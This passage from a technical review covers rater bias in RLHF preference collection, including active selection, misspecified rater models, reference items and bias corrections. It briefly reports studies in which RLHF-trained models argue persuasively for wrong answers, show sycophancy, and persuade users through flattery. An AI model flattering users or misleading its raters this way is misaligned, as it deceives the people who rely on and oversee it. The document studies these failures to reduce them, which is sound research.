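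Shapira and colleagues also used publicly available reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt in a set. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then sampled several responses from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. A small shared bias therefore does more harm when a team optimises heavily against a reward model than when it optimises lightly.

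### How selection concentrates bias

A bias that affects few randomly chosen pairs can affect many of the pairs raters see when the design selects the comparisons. Suppose the true gap between the better and worse response is uniform between 0 and 3 log-odds, and raters add 0.5 log-odds to the longer response. The better response is longer in half the pairs, so the bias favours it in that half and the worse response in the other half.

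The majority is wrong when the bias works against the better response and the true gap is below 0.5. The bias works against the better response in half of the pairs, and the gap is below 0.5 in one sixth of those, so the majority is wrong on 8.3% of all pairs. The table shows what happens when a team selects pairs by the log-odds in the raters' own choices.

| Pairs selected | Share of all pairs | Majority wrong | Longer response is better | Longer response wins the majority |
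|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100% | 8.3% | 50% | 58% |
| Observed log-odds within 1 of zero | 33% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Observed log-odds beyond 1.5 | 50% | 0% | 67% | 67% |

Selecting near ties triples the share of comparisons that the majority of raters gets wrong. A pair looks close at any true gap up to 1.5 if the bias hurts the better response, but only at gaps below 0.5 if the bias helps it. The bias therefore hurts the better response in three quarters of the apparent near ties.

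Because of the same selection, a team that checked only how often longer responses win would miss the bias. Longer responses win exactly half of the selected pairs, which looks like no favouritism, but they are better in only a quarter of them.

Selecting large gaps avoids majority-wrong comparisons, but it does not teach a reward model to ignore length. The observed gap in every selected pair still includes the bonus of 0.5. A reward model that fits the answers exactly learns the bonus along with the quality, so it later gets the same 8.3% of random pairs wrong. The selected pairs also never have a true gap below 1, so they give no direct evidence about the close pairs where the bias changes the verdict. With DPO, the model also trains on pairs in which the longer response wins two thirds of the time.

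Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, give a general formula for this effect. For each comparison, they subtract the human probability of choosing the first response from the AI judge's probability, then multiply the result by the difference in the responses' features. The average of these products shows which way the judge's errors push the reward model. Selection gives some comparisons more weight than they have in a random sample, so errors that cancel over random pairs may no longer cancel over the selected ones. In the length example, the bias towards the better response averages zero over random pairs, −0.25 over apparent near ties and about +0.17 over large gaps. Finding no overall bias on a random sample therefore doesn't show that a judge is safe for active selection.

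Du and colleagues tested several selection rules on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The data also included recorded judgements from 17 AI judges. Each rule added between 256 and 1,024 AI judgements to between 32 and 512 human ones. The table shows how far the resulting policy was from one based on a much larger set of human choices, so lower numbers are better.

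| Selection rule | Regret, in thousandths |
|---|---|
| Starting model, no new answers | 8.86 |
| Random | 4.88 |
| Least predictable choices | 13.42 |
| Most information about human preferences, ignoring judge bias | 2.81 |
| The same, allowing for judge bias | 1.99 |

Choosing the least predictable comparisons did worse than collecting no new answers. Judge bias may not be the only reason, since this rule can also pick many similar pairs. The two information-based rules beat random selection, so active selection can work with biased judges if closeness isn't the only criterion. The practical effect may be small, because accuracy in predicting human choices ranged only from 57.1% to 58.3% across these rules.

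The best rule also needs a fairly good description of the judges' bias. Du and colleagues learned the bias from 8,575 earlier comparisons that had both human and AI answers. In a simulation with much less earlier data, the rule that allowed for bias did worse than the one that ignored it.

### When all the errors go one way

A systematic error can be easier to handle than a random one if the team knows its direction. In one version of the Ulam-Rényi game, the responder may say yes when the truth is no, but never the reverse, so the questioner can trust every no. Dumitriu and Spencer report that, for a fixed number of lies k and a large number of questions q, the questioner can search about

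2^(q+k) / C(q,k)

possibilities. This is 2^k times as many as when lies can go either way.

The factor comes from counting the places where lies could be. With well-balanced questions, about half of the q answers are yes, and only those can be lies, so there are about C(q,k)/2^k ways to place k lies. Being able to search 2^k times as many possibilities is equivalent to saving k questions, so for a million numbers the gain is only about one question per lie.

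The questioner does not need to know the direction of the lies in advance. *Two-batch liar games on a general bounded channel* covers the case where all the lies go the same way, in a direction unknown to the questioner. The advantage is then a factor of 2^(k−1), so finding out the direction takes the equivalent of one question.

With comparison questions, the saving is larger. If raters sometimes wrongly choose the longer response but never wrongly choose the shorter one, a single vote for the shorter response proves that it is better. To guard against k lies, a team then needs only k + 1 votes on a pair instead of 2k + 1. The same saving applies to a fixed list of questions that places a response on a scale of 1,000 positions, if the only possible lie is to rate the response above a reference that is really better. To guard against one lie, the list needs 999 × 2 = 1,998 questions instead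 of 2,997, which is a third fewer.

Knowing the direction of the error can help the team find the better response even when most raters choose the worse one. Suppose raters choose the longer response 90% of the time when it is better and 70% when it is worse. A majority of 40 votes is almost always wrong when the shorter response is better. But the expected share of votes for the shorter response is 10% when the longer one is better and 30% when the shorter one is, so the team can tell the two cases apart. If it chooses the shorter response whenever at least eight of the 40 votes favour it, it will be wrong about 4% of the time when the longer response is better and 6% when the shorter one is.

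Adaptive questioning also regains its advantage in this case. With the right probabilities, Wald's sequential test needs about 20 to 25 votes on average to reach similar error rates. The lead-of-four rule fails on the same comparison because it uses the wrong probabilities.

### Learning from the wrong model of a rater

A team will never have an exact model of its raters. Research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do, examines how much this matters. Much of this research assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often, with log-odds proportional to the difference in value. For a choice between two responses, this assumption gives the Bradley-Terry model.

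Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small difference between their real behaviour and the assumed model can produce a very large error in the inferred rewards. The proof places that difference at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice. They also show that, under a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most proportional to the average difference between the real and assumed behaviour. The condition roughly means that raising an option's reward never makes a person who already prefers it switch to another.

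Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimated chance or cared too much about immediate rewards, and found that small errors in the model of human behaviour produced small errors in the inferred reward. They found the same pattern with a policy that imitated ten people playing a simple spacecraft-landing game, where the reward estimate improved as the assumed behaviour moved closer to the players' real behaviour. But they used demonstrations rather than comparisons, so the results apply only indirectly to preference collection.

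Skalse and Abate object to the way Hong and colleagues measure error, because doubling every reward changes the numbers a great deal but leaves the ranking of policies the same, and two sets of tiny rewards can be numerically close yet rank policies in opposite orders. They also object to the assumption that only one reward function fits the data best, and note that Hong and colleagues leave the log-concavity condition largely unexamined. Skalse and Abate instead measure how differently two reward functions rank policies, and conclude that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

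The length example partly supports both views. Halving the bonus for length from 0.5 to 0.25 also halves the share of random pairs that the majority judges wrongly, from 8.3% to 4.2%, as the optimistic result would suggest. But when the true gap is 0.1 and the worse response is longer, either bonus reverses the verdict. Small errors in the scores therefore matter little to a team that wants good responses on average, but much more to one that wants to rank close competitors.

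Some of the pessimistic results concern problems that do not normally arise when a rater compares two finished responses. Skalse and Abate's earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), found that none of the standard models tolerates a mistake about how actions lead to later states or how much people discount future rewards. It also found that the Boltzmann model tolerates many other kinds of error, but a model that assumes perfect choices tolerates none.

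Precise score gaps inferred from a pool's first weeks of answers may also be unreliable, because the raters are still learning their task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people whose choices improve with experience, so that their average loss compared with the best option shrinks towards zero. In general, their behaviour reveals only which option they like best in each situation, not how they rank the others. Recovering more requires a stronger assumption, such as Boltzmann rationality.

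*Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, reports simulations in which assuming Boltzmann rationality made inference much worse when people were irrational in some other way. Assuming the right kind of irrationality often helped a great deal, even when its strength was wrong, which is the most useful finding for a team that suspects a bias. The same holds in the length example. If the real bonus is 0.5 and the team subtracts 0.3, the share of wrong verdicts on random pairs falls from 8.3% to 3.3%. Subtracting 0.8 would overcorrect and leave 5% wrong, now in favour of shorter responses. Any correction below 1 is better than none, but the team first has to know that length is the problem.

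## Checking for systematic errors and correcting them

Studies of people who judge AI outputs have found several recurring causes of error, which suggest where to look for bias. A team also needs checks that can reveal causes nobody has thought of.

### Flattery, confidence and length

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. They used GPT-4 to compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected raters' choices. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, but agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the features with the largest effects. In a separate test, crowd workers chose between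 a response that corrected a user's misconception and a persuasive one that agreed with it. They mostly chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) re-examined that dataset and two others, using an AI model to grade how far each response agreed with the user's claims. On 299 test items, the model's judgements matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time. The table shows how often the preferred response agreed more with the user, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

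| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dataset | Crowd workers acting as users | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Raters from five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two responses were most often equally agreeable, and the preference for agreement was often larger when the user was right, so raters do not simply reward agreement. But the average can hide a serious problem. Chatbot Arena's overall gap is under nine points, yet its users strongly favoured agreement when they had made an invalid moral claim.

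Raters can also miss factual errors when an answer sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models answer in a cautious, ordinary or assertive tone. Crowd workers, who were told to look facts up, marked factual errors, and the three researchers checked a sample of 300 responses themselves.

| Tone | Errors found by crowd workers | Errors found by researchers |
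|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of responses | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive responses, while the crowd workers found the fewest in them. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their labels are not perfectly neutral, but that seems unlikely to explain an elevenfold difference.

Hosking and colleagues also found that quality ratings rose with length until repetition became a problem. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight skew towards longer responses in the data. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, lists other, less obvious possible causes of bias, including a response's opening words, its formatting and how quickly it appears.

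### Persuasive wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long story was right. The raters could consult the story and saw a model's argument for one of the answers. RLHF barely changed the model's accuracy, but when the model argued for the wrong answer, raters accepted it 41% to 47% of the time before RLHF and 65% to 70% afterwards, depending on the reward model.

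The increase is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the training code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and that the reward model never received the stories. When they fixed these problems in one of the experiments and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the test with human raters. The original study still shows that hurried raters accept many wrong answers when a model argues for them, because raters did this before RLHF too.

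Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found something similar with a different method. Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics, logic and probability, discussed five of them with an AI assistant, and then answered those five again. When participants weren't told the right answers, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time. When they learned the right answer after each conversation, the rates were 21% for the wrong assistant and 67% for the right one. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

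### Raters who use AI

Raters who ask a chatbot for answers are another source of shared error, because they may all copy the same model's mistakes. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, measured chatbot use on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers with records of the studies they had completed. Workers had used ChatGPT for 1% of 712,930 submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted ones. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Researchers paid for nearly all of them, including all 60 for which the instructions clearly prohibited AI and the payment decision was known.

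That 1% may not apply to preference collection. Workers used ChatGPT more often in longer studies, and comparing long responses takes time. Use also varies by platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey in the summer of 2025 and suspected that under 10% of participants on Prolific, but over 80% on Mechanical Turk, had used AI to help write their answers.

Raters who use AI leave fewer clues when they click A or B than when they write an answer. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 had seen AI-generated ones. The clues they mentioned most often were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, and of these only speed can be checked when the answer is a click.

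### What repetition and agreement can show

Asking a rater the same question twice measures consistency. In the three-day experiment reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters repeated their choice in 17 of the 29 comparisons (59%) where they had first called one response slightly better, and in 34 of the other 46 (74%). Repeating questions helps a team see which answers contain the most random error, but it does not reveal a steady bias.

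In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, then scored some pairs again later with the responses in reverse order. They gave exactly the same score for overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases. Combining repetition with a change of order makes the test stricter, but when a score changes, the team cannot tell whether the new order caused it.

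The same study included pairs of identical responses, and raters gave them the top score for similarity in 46 of 48 judgements. Checks like this catch inattentive raters, but attentive raters can still be biased. In an experiment similar to the one on tone, Hosking and colleagues planted responses to the wrong prompt, and crowd workers correctly rated them lower more than 97% of the time. Attention checks also do not reliably catch raters who use AI, because language models can answer the usual ones, as Xu and Malkin note.

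Agreement between raters cannot reveal a bias they share. Two independent raters who are each right 67% of the time agree on 56% of comparisons, and so do two who are each right 33% of the time. People who judged the persuasiveness of arguments in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) agreed 56% of the time, which alone does not show whether they were fairly good judges, poor ones or people with different tastes. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) argues that when agreement is near chance, the majority verdict depends heavily on which raters happened to take part.

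The meaning of an agreement rate also depends on how the team calculates it. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people gave the same verdict only 44% of the time but contradicted each other only 10% of the time, since most of their disagreements involved a tie. Two AI judges gave the same verdict 82% of the time, but they may have been more accurate or just shared the same biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports 72% agreement among three raters on pairs that tested the effect of length. This is slightly below the 75% that three people would average by tossing coins, because the measure counts a 2–1 split as two-thirds agreement.

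Agreement may not expose answers supplied by AI either. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared people and language models on the labelling tasks from 14 published studies. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, their average agreement was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 for agreement with people, so a rater who copied a model's answers might not stand out.

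### Changing one suspected cause

To test for a particular bias, a team can change the suspected cause and keep everything else the same. Order is the easiest to test. If response A wins 70% of the votes when raters see it first and 50% when they see it second, the 20-point difference must come from the order or from chance, because the responses are the same. With 100 votes in each order, the difference would be about three times its standard error. Showing each order to half the raters needs no extra votes, and averaging the two results largely cancels the effect of position. Averaging doesn't correct a bias towards longer responses, because the same response is longer in both orders.

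Matching pairs by length helps to separate other biases from the effect of length. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested AI judges using only pairs in which the rejected response was at most twice as long as the chosen one, which still allows a considerable difference in length. Matching also removes many comparisons in which the longer response is better because it contains more useful information.

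Rewriting a response gives more control, but the new version may differ in quality as well as style. Hosking and colleagues' instruction to sound cautious also lowered the true rate of factual errors, because the responses tended to be shorter and contain fewer claims. Without their own checks, the researchers would not have known how much of the difference in ratings came from tone.

### Reference items

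Tests of a single cause can find only the biases a team already suspects. To find others, the team needs reference items, which are comparisons where it has established the better response independently of its raters. For code, the team can run both programs on a thorough set of tests. For factual questions, an expert can check the responses against reliable sources, without a time limit and before seeing any votes. Many matters of taste have no independent answer, so reference items cannot fully cover most preference datasets.

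The expert should not start from an AI model's suggestion. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label excerpts from community conversations, some of them with suggestions from a language model. People often adopted the suggestions, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. Language models also scored higher when they were evaluated against the labels made with suggestions.

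A set of known traps, such as the 266 misconceptions that Sharma and colleagues used, can show whether raters make a certain type of mistake. To find out how many of its own comparisons most raters get wrong, a team has to draw reference items at random from those comparisons. It should mix these items unmarked into ordinary work so that raters don't take extra care over them.

Suppose the majority of raters is wrong on 5% of comparisons. The chance that n random reference items include none of these comparisons is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59, so a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If the rate is 10%, 29 items are enough, but a rate of 1% requires 299.

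The team also has to tell a majority-wrong item from a chance error. If raters are right 90% of the time on ordinary comparisons, collecting one vote on each of 59 items will produce about six wrong votes by chance. With nine votes per item, the majority is almost never wrong by chance on those comparisons. If each rater has a 30% chance of being right on a majority-wrong item, the majority of nine votes will be wrong about 90% of the time. The team then needs 65 items instead of 59, or 585 votes in total, for a 95% chance of finding one.

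Estimating the rate takes many more items. If the majority is wrong on three of 59 items, the best estimate is about 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%. Estimating the rate to within two percentage points would take about 460 items, and to within one point about 1,800, because halving the margin of error requires four times as many items. If establishing each answer takes $10 of expert time, 59 items cost $590 and 1,800 cost $18,000.

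### Keeping a random share of the budget

Adaptive selection distorts the measured error rate because the selected comparisons are not a random sample. Suppose that after early votes, 200 of 1,000 comparisons look close and 800 look clear. The team sends each close comparison to an expert with 50% probability and each clear one with 5% probability. The table shows the expected results.

| | Close | Clear | Total |
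|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Majority-wrong | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Checked by an expert | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Found to be majority-wrong | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Weight of each checked item | 2 | 20 | |
| Weighted number wrong | 40 | 20 | 60 |

The true rate is 6%, but 21 of the 140 checked items, or 15%, are wrong. To correct this, the team weights each item by one divided by its chance of selection. Each close item then counts as two comparisons and each clear item as 20, so the 140 items represent all 1,000 comparisons. The weighted number of wrong items is 60, which gives a rate of 6%.

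The expert found 21 majority-wrong comparisons in the selected sample, and would have found about eight in 140 random items. But the estimate of the overall rate is no more precise than one from a random sample, because it depends heavily on a few clear items. It would have been 4% if the expert had found no errors among the 40 clear comparisons, and 8% if the expert had found two.

Reweighting works only if every comparison has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. If the team checks only close comparisons, reweighting cannot reveal the 20 cases in which raters clearly favoured the worse response. An adaptive design should reserve part of its budget for comparisons drawn at random from the whole pool. With a reserve of 10%, every comparison keeps at least a tenth of the chance it would have under random selection, so none needs more than ten times the weight it would have there. The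 team should record these chances when it selects the comparisons, because it may not be able to reconstruct them after the reward model has changed.

With a budget of 5,000 answers, a 10% reserve is enough for nine votes on each of about 55 randomly chosen comparisons, fewer than the 65 in the earlier calculation. Expert checks on those comparisons are not included in this budget.

### Expert review and different questions

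Experts can correct the verdicts as well as measure the error rate. At $10 per comparison, reviewing all 200 close comparisons in the example would cost $2,000 and could correct 40 verdicts, or $50 per correction. Reviewing the 800 clear ones would cost $8,000 and could correct 20, or $400 per correction. Expert review is therefore most useful when the errors are concentrated in a group the team can identify. It fails if the experts share the raters' bias or have too little time. Wen and colleagues' raters for the story questions included teachers, writers and editors, and they still accepted many wrong answers when they had three minutes for each.

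A more specific question can draw raters' attention to something they overlook. Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors affected overall quality scores much less than refusals did, so asking directly about facts could reveal errors that don't show up in an overall preference. They paid £0.60 per pair for a checklist of errors, twice the £0.30 they paid for overall scores.

However, crowd workers missed most of the factual errors in assertive responses even though they were using a checklist. They also reported more factual errors in the responses to the wrong prompt, although being off topic does not make a statement false. Asking a different question fails when raters cannot judge what it asks about, or when their overall impression affects every answer.

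### Assistance and a more varied pool

An AI assistant can help raters notice errors, but it can also persuade them to accept its own. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged AI answers, half of which were wrong. They accepted many wrong answers when shown an explanation that only supported the answer. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was lowest when participants had seen points both for and against each answer.

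Assistance may not save time. Schroeder and colleagues recorded an average of 54 seconds per item without suggestions and 78 seconds with them, although some of the increase may come from an extra question about the suggestions' quality. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that assistance is most dangerous when raters never learn whether the assistant was right. A team could tell raters the answers to some reference items, but it would then need different items to test them.

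A more varied pool helps if the groups in it have different biases. Suppose 60% of the current raters would choose the worse response. If half the votes come from a new group where only 30% would do so, the overall share falls to 45% and the majority favours the better response. But the margin is small, so it would take many votes to get a reliable verdict. If instead 45% of the new group would choose the worse response, the overall share is 52.5% and the majority is still wrong.

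Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative pools of raters. The small preference for agreement in Community Alignment is consistent with that advice, but the three datasets also differ in their prompts and instructions, so these results do not show that a varied pool caused the difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest giving some types of comparison more or less weight before training, so that the data does not reward agreement most strongly where users need correction.

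Recruiting raters from different groups offers little protection if they all consult the same chatbot. Removing the few heaviest chatbot users would help more, if the team could identify them. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, excluding the 5% of workers with the most assisted submissions lowered the rate of such submissions from 1% to 0.4%. Technical barriers can reduce data quality, as happened when Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk.

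### A bias term in the reward model

If the team knows the cause of a bias, it can include that cause in the reward model. For length, the log-odds of choosing response A become

- a − b + β if A is longer
- a − b − β if B is longer

where a and b are the scores for quality and β is the bonus for length. The team estimates β along with the scores, then leaves it out when it uses the reward model to train the main model. In the linear reward models that Liu and colleagues describe, this means adding one more feature to a logistic regression.

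Longer responses may also be better, so the team needs outside information to estimate β, such as pairs that experts judge equally good. If raters choose the longer response in 62% of these pairs, β is about 0.49. One vote on each of 400 such pairs would give a margin of error of about ±0.2. That would be accurate enough in the earlier length example, where the true bonus was 0.5 and any correction below 1 was better than none.

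A bias term is cheap because it can be fitted to answers the team has already paid for, but it corrects only the source of error it models. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting for length alone can shift training towards other features that raters like, most likely flattery and confidence. It also cites experiments by Bu and colleagues (2025) in which two other length corrections each lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer response.

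A team should therefore test any remedy on new reference items, including some where the feature it corrects for is a real advantage. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the majority-wrong rate from 5% to 2.5%, the team needs about 900 random items without the remedy and another 900 with it. On a set of known traps where the majority is wrong 40% of the time, detecting a fall to 20% takes about 80 items in each group, but the result applies only to comparisons like those traps.
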